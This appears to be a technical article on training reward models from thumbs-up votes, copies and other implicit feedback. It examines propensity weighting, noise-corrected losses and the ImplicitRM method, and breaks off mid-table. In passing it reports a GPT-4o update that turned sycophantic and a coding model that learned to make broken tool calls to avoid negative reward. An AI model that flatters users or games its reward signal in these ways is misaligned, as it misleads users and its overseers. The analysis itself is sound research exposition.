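# When unbiasedness guarantees for reward learning fail to deliver reliable reward models

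## What is a reward model trained on, and what does "unbiased" mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a language model to give responses that people like. Developers collect people's judgments of responses and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how much people would like the response. They then train the language model to write responses that score well.

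Paid annotators judge whatever the developers put in front of them. Companies with many users can also collect judgments from thumbs up, copied answers and heart emojis. These are cheap and abundant, and they come from the people the product is for. But users react to only a small, non-random part of what they read. Several groups of researchers have designed training methods that correct for the missing reactions, and have proved that the corrected training loss is "unbiased". Such a proof does not settle whether the reward model will be reliable, or whether it will lead to a good language model.

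### From judgments to a policy

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early account of the method from the AI company Anthropic, describes the usual two stages. In the first, crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two candidate responses at each turn, and the researchers trained a reward model to score the picked response higher. In the second, the language model responded to prompts from the same data and to some machine-written ones, and the researchers used the reward model's score as the reward for reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

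The language model in this second stage is the policy, written $\pi$. For a prompt $q$ it gives each possible response $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid q)$. The model that training starts from is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $\hat r$ for the learned reward, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(q,a)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

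The second term is a fine for moving away from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets its size. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has drifted from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid q) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)}.$$

The divergence is the average, over responses that the new policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is than under the reference policy. Suppose only two responses are possible. If the reference policy wrote each half the time and the new policy writes one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. If the reference policy wrote that favoured response only 1% of the time, the divergence is 3.8. So the penalty falls mostly on responses that the reference policy hardly ever wrote, which is also where a reward model has usually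 seen the least data. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations as of 2026 use this penalty to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model (overoptimisation).

How much the penalty restrains the policy depends on $\beta$. The Anthropic researchers set $\beta$ to 0.001 and typically saw divergences below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points of reward. On their scale, a difference of 0.1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time. They said the penalty might be unnecessary.

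The maximisation also has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^{*}(a \mid q) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\, \exp\!\big(\hat r(q,a)/\beta\big).$$

The learned reward appears in an exponent. With $\beta = 0.1$, scoring half a point above another response multiplies a response's relative odds by about 150, whether the half point is real or an error in the reward model.

### Comparisons, ratings and behaviour

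Most reward models learn from comparisons, and the usual statistical model of a comparison is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a hidden score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 at

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one point gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of three points gives it 95%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is logistic regression on reward differences.

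The model's predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes none of them. The data therefore identify the differences between scores but not their level. For example, two excellent responses and two terrible ones can produce the same comparison. A quantity is identified if the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the whole model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, which seems right given how noisy the judgments are. Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

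A rating judges a single response, for example on a scale of one to five or with a thumbs up or down. Lambert notes that developers mostly train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary information. But unlike a comparison, a rating indicates how good a response is in absolute terms, and a reward model trained on yes-or-no ratings can be an ordinary classifier that outputs the probability that a user approves.

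Implicit feedback is behaviour that developers take as a sign of approval, without asking the user anything. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses copying as its standard example. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, turns users' responses to its Composer model into reward signals and can release a new version every five hours. The measures it reports include whether the model's edits survive in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

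When workers are paid to compare items, almost every item they see gets a label, though the Anthropic researchers dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference. Users leave most items unlabeled, so someone has to decide how to interpret a missing label.

### What the log contains

Wang and colleagues supply a notation for this. $X$ is a prompt together with a response. $Y^*$ is the user's true approval, 1 or 0, which nobody observes directly. $T$ is 1 if the user is in a position to act on that opinion and does so, and 0 otherwise. The recorded positive feedback is the product

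$$Y = Y^* \cdot T,$$

so a copy appears only when the user both approves and acts. The propensity is the probability of acting on a given response, $e(X) = P(T=1 \mid X)$. It varies a great deal. Users often copy a good answer to a factual question into a document, but they rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it.

How bad this is depends on whether the log contains $T$.

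| Approves ($Y^*$) | Acts ($T$) | $Y$ | Entry in a log of thumbs up and down | Entry in a log of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | thumbs up | copy |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | thumbs down | nothing |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing | nothing |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing | nothing |

When users can vote thumbs up or thumbs down, developers know who voted and how, but not what the people who didn't vote thought. OpenAI added such votes as an extra reward signal for an update to its GPT-4o model, then withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model had started to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and that the company thought the votes had probably contributed.

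When the log records copies, three of the four rows look identical. A user who read a bad answer and would have copied a good one leaves the same blank as a user who loved the answer but never copies anything, so the log has no certain negatives. A feedback button can also produce a log like this, so the problem is not limited to implicit feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used heart-shaped "Love" reactions to Meta's chatbot, which users attach to about 0.1% of messages. Its training set had a million examples, with the share of Love reactions raised to 10% and every other message labelled 0.

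A classifier trained that way estimates the chance that a user gives a heart, which is roughly the propensity times the chance of approval. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to measure true satisfaction. Their results still show the gap between hearts and satisfaction. Hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often at the end of a conversation, and the reward model sometimes scored appropriate refusals too low because users seldom put a heart on a refusal.

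Developers can themselves cause feedback to be missing. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded any case where Composer called a software tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded case never earned a negative reward. They fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

### Bias, variance and consistency

Suppose half of an assistant's responses are factual answers and half are chat. Users approve of 60% of the factual answers and 80% of the chat. They vote up or down on half of the factual answers and a tenth of the chat, and within each type, whether they vote doesn't depend on whether they approve. A developer wants to estimate the overall approval rate. This rate is the estimand, and its true value is 70%.

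The developer could treat silence as disapproval and divide the number of thumbs up by the number of responses. They could instead ignore silence and divide by the number of votes. A third option is to weight each thumbs up by one over its propensity, so that it counts as 2 for a factual answer and 10 for chat, and then divide the total by the number of responses.

| Estimator | Average result | Bias | Mean squared error, 100 responses | Mean squared error, 10,000 responses |
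|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as disapproval | 0.19 | −0.51 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Votes only | 0.63 | −0.07 | 0.012 | 0.0045 |
| Weighted by propensity | 0.70 | 0 | 0.041 | 0.0004 |

An estimator's bias is its average result over many repeated samples minus the estimand. The estimator is unbiased if its bias is zero. Its variance is the average squared distance between each result and the average result, so it measures how much the results vary from sample to sample. Its mean squared error is the average squared distance between each result and the estimand, which equals the squared bias plus the variance.

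The weighted estimator is the only unbiased one here, yet with 100 responses it does worse than averaging the votes. A sample of that size contains about four thumbs up on chat, each weighted by 10, so one more or one fewer moves the estimate by ten percentage points. With 10,000 responses, this random variation mostly averages out and the weighted estimator is clearly best. It is also consistent, meaning it converges to the true value as the data grow without limit. The average of the votes also converges, but to 0.63 instead of the true value. Consistency differs from unbiasedness because a consistent estimator can be slightly off on average in every finite sample, as long as that error shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

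Treating silence as disapproval also reverses the ranking, scoring factual answers at 0.30 and chat at 0.08 even though users like the chat better. A policy trained on those scores would learn to favor factual answers over chat, and no amount of extra data would correct this.

The weighted estimator needed the two propensities, 0.5 and 0.1. The example gives them, but in practice a developer usually has to estimate them with another model.

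### An unbiased loss, an accurate reward, a good policy

In reward modelling the thing to be estimated is a training loss. If developers could see every user's true approval, they would choose the reward model $\hat r$ that minimises the ideal loss over all $N$ responses,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ideal}}(\hat r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\, Y_i^* \log \hat r(X_i) + (1-Y_i^*) \log\big(1-\hat r(X_i)\big) \Big],$$

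where $\hat r(X)$ is now a probability of approval. The loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to responses users approved of and low ones to the rest. Nobody can compute it from a log with blanks. The methods of Wang and colleagues and others replace it with a loss that the log does allow, and their theorems state that the replacement is unbiased: take any one fixed reward model, average its replacement loss over repeated logs, and the result equals the average ideal loss.

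Unbiasedness is a statement about averages, but accuracy is a property of the one model trained on the one log the company has. What counts as accurate depends on how the reward is used. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. Correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several responses, but not quite enough for training with a KL penalty, where the size of each reward gap enters the exponent and determines how far the policy moves.

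A good policy produces responses that people approve of, and these may differ from the responses in the log. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model trained on helpfulness data was well calibrated, so when it predicted a preference with 80% probability, people had that preference about 80% of the time. But once the researchers trained policies against their reward models, the predictions stopped matching crowdworkers' judgments of those policies.

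A company can prove that its loss is unbiased and still not know whether its reward model is accurate. Even if the reward model is accurate, the company may not know whether the policy trained on it will be good. When does an unbiased loss lead to an accurate reward model, and when does an accurate reward model lead to a good policy?

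## How do the unbiased methods work, and what do their theorems assume?

Unbiased methods adjust the loss on each recorded response so that the adjustments cancel the effects of missing and mistaken feedback, on average over the logs the same users might have produced. The right adjustment depends on how users' opinions turn into log entries, and the theorems assume that the developer knows this.

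Let $\hat r(X)$ be the approval probability that the reward model gives a response. The true loss, $\ell^*$, depends on the user's opinion of the response. It equals $\ell_1 = -\log \hat r(X)$ if the user approves and $\ell_0 = -\log(1-\hat r(X))$ if the user does not.

### Weighting by the propensity

In a log of thumbs up and down, the developer can see which responses got a vote ($T=1$) and, for now, can treat each vote as the voter's true opinion. Inverse propensity weighting multiplies the loss on each response by $T/e(X)$, where $e(X)$ is the probability that a response with features $X$ gets a vote. Responses without a vote get zero weight, and a response with a one-in-ten chance of a vote gets a weight of ten when it receives one.

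To see why this works, hold the response and the user's opinion fixed, so that only the decision to vote is random:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{T}{e(X)}\,\ell^* \,\Big|\, X, Y^*\right] = \frac{P(T=1 \mid X, Y^*)}{e(X)}\,\ell^* = \ell^*.$$

The first step holds because the average of a 0-or-1 variable is the probability that it equals 1. The second cancels the numerator against the denominator, which is valid only if $P(T=1 \mid X, Y^*) = e(X)$. This means that among users who read the same response, those who like it and those who don't must be equally likely to vote. Statisticians write this as $T \perp Y^* \mid X$, "$T$ is independent of $Y^*$ given $X$". Averaging over all responses then gives the ideal loss.

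The propensity in the denominator also has to be the true one. With an estimate $\hat e(X)$ in its place, the result is $\ell^*$ times $e(X)/\hat e(X)$. The true propensity $e(X)$ also has to be positive for every response. If nobody ever votes on refusals, for example, refusals never enter the weighted loss, whatever the weights are.

The independence condition is easy to overlook because it can fail even when the propensity is right. In the earlier example, users approved of 60% of factual answers and voted on half of them. Suppose satisfied users vote 60% of the time and dissatisfied users 35%. The overall propensity is still 0.5, but thumbs up now appear on 36% of the answers, so dividing by 0.5 gives an estimated approval rate of 72% instead of 60%. The correct weights would be 1/0.6 for a thumbs up and 1/0.35 for a thumbs down.

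The method comes from survey sampling. In 1952, the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson showed how to estimate a population total from a sample in which some units were more likely to be selected than others. They divided each sampled value by its unit's probability of selection, which survey designers know because they choose it. In 1983, Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced the term "propensity score" for the probability that a person receives a treatment, given what the researcher knows about that person. They were concerned with observational studies, in which nobody sets this probability and the researcher has to estimate it.

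Tobias Schnabel and colleagues introduced the weights to recommender systems in 2016, defining the propensity as the chance that a user rates a given item. In 2017, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues used them for search ranking, where people rarely click on results far down the page because they rarely look there. A search engine can measure how much position affects clicks by swapping results between positions, but a chatbot developer usually has to rely on a model to estimate how likely a user is to react to a given paragraph.

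### Correcting mistaken votes

People also press the wrong button, vote carelessly or follow the crowd. Let $V$ be the recorded vote, 1 for up and 0 for down. If a user approves, let $\mu$ be the probability that they vote down. If a user disapproves, let $\nu$ be the probability that they vote up. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows how to correct any bounded loss for such errors when the flip rates $\mu$ and $\nu$ are known.

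The idea is to find two new losses, $\tilde\ell_1$ for a recorded thumbs up and $\tilde\ell_0$ for a recorded thumbs down, whose average over the errors is the true loss. That gives one equation for users who approve and one for users who don't:

$$(1-\mu)\,\tilde\ell_1 + \mu\,\tilde\ell_0 = \ell_1, \qquad \nu\,\tilde\ell_1 + (1-\nu)\,\tilde\ell_0 = \ell_0.$$

The solution is

$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

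Suppose 20% of satisfied users vote down by mistake, 10% of dissatisfied users vote up by mistake, and the reward model gives a response a 90% chance of approval. The ordinary loss for a thumbs up is 0.11. The corrected loss is −0.52 for a thumbs up and 2.62 for a thumbs down. Satisfied users vote up 80% of the time and down 20% of the time, so their average corrected loss is also 0.11. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that the corrected loss can be negative even when the original loss never is.

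The denominator is zero when $\mu + \nu = 1$. In that case satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to vote up, so the vote contains no information about the opinion. The theorem therefore requires $\mu + \nu < 1$.

Natarajan and colleagues prove more than unbiasedness. Their main result covers the model that training picks, even though that model may owe its low loss on one particular log to luck. If $\hat f$ minimises the corrected loss over a class $\mathcal F$ of models on $n$ examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its average loss $R$ on correct labels satisfies

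$$R(\hat f) \le \min_{f \in \mathcal F} R(f) + \frac{8L}{1-\mu-\nu}\,\mathfrak{R}(\mathcal F) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the original loss can change as the prediction changes, and $\mathfrak{R}(\mathcal F)$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well models in the class can fit random noise. If the class has limited flexibility, this complexity shrinks as the data grow. With enough data, the chosen model therefore does nearly as well as the best in its class, although noisier labels require more data. A developer would want this sort of guarantee, but it too assumes that the flip rates are right.

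These methods need the error rates, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes this need as the bottleneck in applying them. Natarajan and colleagues assume known rates in their theory and tune them by cross-validation in their experiments. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, instead assume that at least one item is certain to please its user and at least one is certain to displease. Suppose the most popular kind of item gets a positive rating 80% of the time. The method assumes that all of those users liked it, so it treats the other 20% of ratings as errors and sets $\mu = 0.2$. It sets $\nu$ to the lowest rate of positive ratings, on the assumption that all of the users who gave those ratings disliked the item. If a few users did dislike the most popular kind of item, the method counts their accurate negative ratings as errors.

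Their formula for the bias also shows the effect of using a wrong rate. If the true rates are 0.2 and 0.1 but a developer uses 0.1 for both, the corrected loss for a satisfied user averages $0.875\,\ell_1 + 0.125\,\ell_0$. This is the loss that would be right for a user with a one-in-eight chance of disapproving.

All of this assumes that every response has the same two flip rates. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that the rates vary, because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. They ran software that flags suspicious labels on five public datasets, and it flagged between 1.4% and 48% of the examples, depending on the dataset. That shows only that datasets differ, but the argument about ambiguous prompts is plausible without it. If a user asks an assistant to reschedule a meeting for 10 a.m. and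 it picks 2 p.m., nearly everyone will agree that this is wrong, but it is much less clear whether an upset user needs practical advice or sympathy.

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) let both rates vary with the response. The algebra stays the same with $\mu(X)$ and $\nu(X)$ in place of $\mu$ and $\nu$, and their unbiasedness theorem explicitly assumes that the rates in the formula are the true ones. They note that noisy feedback alone generally does not identify such rates, so their method uses a small set of clean labels, for example from experts. It adjusts the estimated rates until the corrected labels on the noisy data resemble the clean labels on similar responses.

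### A missing copy as a one-sided mistake

In a log of copies, the developer sees only $Y = Y^* \cdot T$. The two corrections then turn out to be the same thing. A user who approves but doesn't copy leaves a 0 where a perfect log would have a 1, which is a flip with probability $\mu(X) = 1 - e(X)$. A user who disapproves never leaves a 1, so $\nu = 0$. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) treats missing labels as a special case of noisy labels in the same way. Putting these rates into the corrected loss gives

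$$\frac{Y}{e(X)}\,\ell_1 + \left(1 - \frac{Y}{e(X)}\right)\ell_0.$$

The loss counts every uncopied response as disliked, so each copied response also has to correct for liked responses that users didn't copy. If users copy a tenth of the chat replies they like, each copy contributes $10\,\ell_1 - 9\,\ell_0$. For each copied reply there are, on average, nine others that users liked but the loss counted as disliked. The $-9\,\ell_0$ cancels those nine errors, and nine of the ten $\ell_1$ terms count the replies as liked instead.

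The independence assumption matters less here than in a log of votes. A dissatisfied user who "acts" leaves no record in the log, so the formula needs only the probability that a *satisfied* user copies the response. Independence guarantees that this probability equals the overall propensity, but a developer who somehow knew the rate among satisfied users would not need the assumption.

That rate is much harder to estimate than the propensity in a log of votes. With votes, a developer can train a classifier to predict which items get one, as Li and colleagues do for ratings with logistic regression. A log of copies doesn't record $T$, so a classifier can't be trained to predict it.

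### Both corrections at once: CausalRM

In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) propose a method for training reward models on observational feedback, their term for clicks, copies and upvotes collected outside controlled conditions. This feedback can have both gaps and mistakes. The method models how errors enter the feedback and uses that model to build a loss, which the researchers prove equivalent to the loss on error-free feedback. It then weights the training examples by propensity scores, because the responses that attract feedback differ from those the reward model will later have to score.

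Li and colleagues, three of whom also worked on CausalRM, had already combined the two corrections for recommender systems. Their estimator, in the notation used here, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{T_i}{\hat e(X_i)}\;\tilde\ell\big(\hat r(X_i), V_i\big),$$

where $\tilde\ell$ is $\tilde\ell_1$ for a vote up and $\tilde\ell_0$ for a vote down. The proof uses both of the arguments above. Averaging over mistaken votes turns $\tilde\ell$ into the true loss $\ell^*$, and averaging over who votes cancels the weight. For this to work, the flip rates have to be right among the people who actually vote. If careless users vote more often than careful ones, an error rate measured on all users will be too low.

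This estimator needs both the propensities and the flip rates to be correct, because an error in either can bias the estimate. The same paper's doubly robust version tolerates wrong propensities if a second model is correct, but it still needs the true flip rates.

CausalRM attributes the bias in feedback to users preferring to rate responses they feel strongly about, which makes the independence condition look doubtful. If the text of a response predicts how strongly people will feel, then a propensity that depends on the text can correct for this. But two people can read the same answer, and the one who hates it may be more likely to vote, which is the situation in which the weights gave 72% instead of 60%.

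### ImplicitRM, step by step

ImplicitRM is the method that Wang and colleagues designed for logs of copies, where both $Y^*$ and $T$ are hidden. It estimates approval and propensity together. The researchers sort responses into four groups, which match the four rows of the earlier table of approving and acting:

- positive and active (PA): the user approves and acts, so a copy appears
- negative and active (NA): the user would have copied a good response, but this one was bad
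- positive and passive (PP): the user approves but doesn't copy
- negative and passive (NP): the user disapproves and wouldn't have copied anyway

A copied response certainly belongs to PA. An uncopied one could belong to any of the other three, so ImplicitRM gives each of them a probability. It uses two estimators: the reward model $\hat r(X)$, which estimates the chance of approval, and a propensity model $\hat e(X)$. If approving and acting are independent given the response, the chance of each combination is a product. For example, the chance of PP is $\hat r(1-\hat e)$. The absence of a copy rules out PA, which had probability $\hat r \hat e$, so the remaining three have to be divided by $1 - \hat r \hat e$ to add up to one. For an uncopied response,

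$$\phi^{\text{NA}} = \frac{(1-\hat r)\,\hat e}{1-\hat r \hat e}, \qquad \phi^{\text{PP}} = \frac{\hat r\,(1-\hat e)}{1-\hat r \hat e}, \qquad \phi^{\text{NP}} = \frac{(1-\hat r)(1-\hat e)}{1-\hat r \hat e},$$

and $\phi^{\text{PA}} = 0$. For a copied response, $\phi^{\text{PA}} = 1$ and the others are zero. The published formulas also add a tiny constant $\varepsilon$ to each numerator and $3\varepsilon$ to the denominator.

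Suppose the rates in the earlier example are now rates of copying, so that users approve of 80% of chat replies and copy a tenth of them, and approve of 60% of factual answers and copy half of them.

| Uncopied response | $\hat r$ | $\hat e$ | $\phi^{\text{NA}}$ | $\phi^{\text{PP}}$ | $\phi^{\text{NP}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Factual answer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

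When a user doesn't copy a chat reply, there is still a 78% chance that they liked it. Users copy half of the factual answers they like, so not copying one lowers the chance that they liked it from 60% to 43%.

These probabilities become the training labels. Let $a = \phi^{\text{PA}} + \phi^{\text{PP}}$ be the estimated chance that the user approved, and $t = \phi^{\text{PA}} + \phi^{\text{NA}}$ the estimated chance that the user was ready to act. The two losses are ordinary cross-entropy losses with fractional labels:

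$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}} = -\frac1N \sum_i \Big[a_i \log \hat r(X_i) + (1-a_i)\log\big(1-\hat r(X_i)\big)\Big],$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{prop}} = -\frac1N \sum_i \Big[t_i \log \hat e(X_i) + (1-t_i)\log\big(1-\hat e(X_i)\big)\Big].$$

Wang and colleagues derive these losses from maximum likelihood, which chooses the estimators that make the observed copies most probable. The likelihood is hard to maximise because the groups are hidden, so they maximise a lower bound on it, an average over the groups weighted by the $\phi$'s. Each group's probability is the product of a factor for approving and a factor for acting. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the bound separates into one loss for each estimator.

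Before training, a frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a vector of numbers. The two estimators are small neural networks that take this vector as input. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Compute $\hat r$ and $\hat e$ for every response in the batch.
2. Use them to compute the four group probabilities.
3. Apply a stop-gradient to the group probabilities, which tells the training software to treat them as constants.
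4. Compute the two losses.
5. Change the parameters of $\hat r$ to reduce $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$, and those of $\hat e$ to reduce $\mathcal L_{\text{prop}}$.

The next step computes new group probabilities from the updated estimators. The expectation–maximisation algorithm, a standard method for data with hidden variables, similarly alternates between guessing the hidden values and refitting the model.

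Wang and colleagues include the stop-gradient to stabilise training. Without it, the reward model could lower its loss by changing its own labels. For an uncopied response, $a$ approaches 0 or 1 as $\hat r$ does, and the loss approaches 0 in both cases. So the model could reach a loss near zero just by outputting an $\hat r$ close to either 0 or 1 for every uncopied response.

### Theorem 3.2 and its premise

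Theorem 3.2 in the ImplicitRM paper states that $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ is an unbiased estimator of the ideal loss if the estimated group probabilities equal the true posterior probabilities. A posterior probability here is the chance that a response belongs to a group, given its text and whether the user copied it.

The proof is short. Under the premise, adding the two groups in which the user approves gives

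$$a = \phi^{\text{PA}} + \phi^{\text{PP}} = P(Y^*=1 \mid Y, X).$$

Now average over whether a copy appears:

$$\mathbb E[a \mid X] = P(Y=1 \mid X)\cdot 1 + P(Y=0 \mid X)\,P(Y^*=1 \mid Y=0, X) = P(Y^*=1 \mid X).$$

In the chat example, users copy 8% of replies, which get the label 1, and the other 92% get the label 0.78. The average label is 0.80, the true approval rate. Because $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ is linear in $a$, its average is the same as if the labels were the users' true opinions.

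The published proof ends by equating this average with the ideal loss on the particular responses in the log. Strictly, the two are equal only after also averaging over the users' opinions. Inverse propensity weighting and the noise correction are unbiased even when every user's opinion stays fixed, but ImplicitRM isn't, because it gives an uncopied chat reply the label 0.78 whether or not that user liked it. This difference hardly matters for learning an approval rate.

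The premise matters a great deal more. The group probabilities come from $\hat r$, the reward model that the loss is supposed to train. For an uncopied response, and leaving $\varepsilon$ aside, dividing one group probability by another gives

$$\frac{\phi^{\text{PP}}}{\phi^{\text{NP}}} = \frac{\hat r(X)}{1-\hat r(X)}.$$

If approving and acting are independent given the response, the true posteriors have the same ratio with the true approval rate in place of $\hat r$. So the estimated group probabilities can equal the true ones only if $\hat r(X)$ already equals the true approval rate. By the same argument with NA and NP, $\hat e(X)$ must equal the true propensity. The theorem therefore guarantees an unbiased loss only when the reward model is already correct.

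Wang and colleagues' theorem implies that a correct pair of estimators is a resting point of the algorithm, meaning that if training arrives there, the average update leaves both estimators unchanged. The method needs this property, but the theorem gives no reason to think that training will reach a correct pair from a wrong starting point, and it doesn't rule out that wrong pairs are resting points too. Wang and colleagues also don't prove a bound like that of Natarajan and colleagues on the error of the model that training ends up choosing.

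The other methods can at least get their propensities or flip rates elsewhere, such as from an experiment or a set of clean labels. The table lists what each unbiasedness result requires.

| Method | What must be right | What must be independent | What must be positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting, on votes | The propensity $e(X)$, and the votes themselves | Voting and approving, given the response | $e(X)$ |
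| Noise correction, Natarajan and colleagues | The flip rates $\mu$ and $\nu$ | Errors and the response, given the user's opinion | $1-\mu-\nu$ |
| Noise correction, CleanRM | The flip rates $\mu(X)$ and $\nu(X)$ of every response | Nothing further, since the rates may vary with both response and opinion | $1-\mu(X)-\nu(X)$ |
| Noise correction with propensity weights, as in Li and colleagues and CausalRM | The propensity and the flip rates | Voting and approving, given the response; voting and making an error, given the response and the opinion | $e(X)$ and one minus the sum of the flip rates |
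| ImplicitRM | All four group probabilities, and so both the reward model and the propensity model | Acting and approving, given the response | Theorem 3.2 names nothing, but if $e(X)=0$ the log contains no information about approval |

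## Can the data show whether the propensity or stratification model is right?

The data can only partly show whether the model is right. A log of copies shows how often users copy each kind of response, but not how often they like it or how often liking it leads them to copy it. Many pairs of approval rates and propensities produce the same log, and the methods above need the right pair. A log of votes also shows who responded, but that still isn't enough to fully check the model.

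### One number, two unknowns

Let $s(X)$ be the share of users who copy response $X$, $y(X)$ the share who approve of it, and $e(X)$ the probability that a user who approves goes on to copy it. Users copy only what they approve of, so

$$s(X) = y(X)\,e(X).$$

With enough data, a developer can estimate $s(X)$ very precisely. But the log contains no information about $y(X)$ or $e(X)$ beyond $s(X)$. Suppose users copy response A 40% of the time and response B 10% of the time. Here are two explanations.

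| | Approve of A | Copy A if they approve | Approve of B | Copy B if they approve | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal propensities | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% | A |
| Unequal propensities | 40% | 100% | 100% | 10% | B |

Both explanations fit the data perfectly, yet they rank the responses in opposite orders. More data would only make the 40% and 10% figures more precise. Testing predictions on held-out data, the usual way to check a model, wouldn't help either, because both explanations predict the same copies.

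A propensity can't exceed 1, so the approval rate is at least the copying rate:

$$s(X) \le y(X) \le 1.$$

That puts A's approval rate between 40% and 100%, and B's between 10% and 100%. The upper limit is 100% for every response, so without further assumptions, copying rates can't show that one response is better than another unless users copy one of them every time.

The log can still rule out some models. If a model's approval rate and propensity multiply to 0.3 for responses that users copy 40% of the time, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. This check takes little effort and is worth making, but a model with the wrong approval rate and propensity can still pass if their product is right.

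Recommender systems have the same problem. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, a 2019 paper, models the probability of a click as the probability that the user sees an item times the probability that the item is relevant, and neither of these two probabilities appears in the data. Machine-learning researchers study the general case as learning from positive and unlabeled data. A typical example is a medical database, where an undiagnosed patient may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) calls the problem ill-defined when the propensities are unknown.

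*Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Liu, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a construction that can be applied to copies. Users liked some of the uncopied responses. Suppose we relabel a random portion of those as disliked. The responses themselves don't change, so the data look the same, but the supposed share of liked responses is smaller. Any smaller share fits the data equally well.

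### Where ImplicitRM's training stops

ImplicitRM estimates the approval rate with $\hat r$ and the propensity with $\hat e$, and uses both to give each uncopied response a fractional label. A short calculation shows what this training can learn. Take a response that users copy at rate $s$, average over a very large log, and set the small constant $\varepsilon$ to zero. The average approval label is

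$$\bar a = s + (1-s)\,\frac{\hat r(1-\hat e)}{1-\hat r\hat e}.$$

The first term comes from copies, which get the label 1, and the second from uncopied responses. Subtracting the current estimate and simplifying gives

$$\bar a - \hat r = \frac{1-\hat r}{1-\hat r\hat e}\,\big(s - \hat r\hat e\big).$$

For the average label $\bar t$ of the propensity model, the same steps give

$$\bar t - \hat e = \frac{1-\hat e}{1-\hat r\hat e}\,\big(s - \hat r\hat e\big).$$

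Training moves each estimate towards its average label. Both estimates rise when the product $\hat r\hat e$ is below the copying rate and fall when it is above. When the product equals the copying rate, each average label equals the current estimate, so the average update is zero. Every pair with this product is therefore a fixed point, not only the correct pair. For response A, these pairs include an approval rate of 80% with a propensity of 50%, and an approval rate of 50% with a propensity of 80%.

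Which fixed point does training reach? Suppose the estimators can take a separate value for each response, and each step sets them equal to their average labels. The formulas then show that each step multiplies $1-\hat r$ and $1-\hat e$ by the same number, $(1-s)/(1-\hat r\hat e)$. Their ratio never changes, so the starting values determine how the copying rate ends up divided between approval and propensity. For response B, which users copy 10% of the time, three different starts give:

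| Starting $\hat r$ | Starting $\hat e$ | Final $\hat r$ | Final $\hat e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
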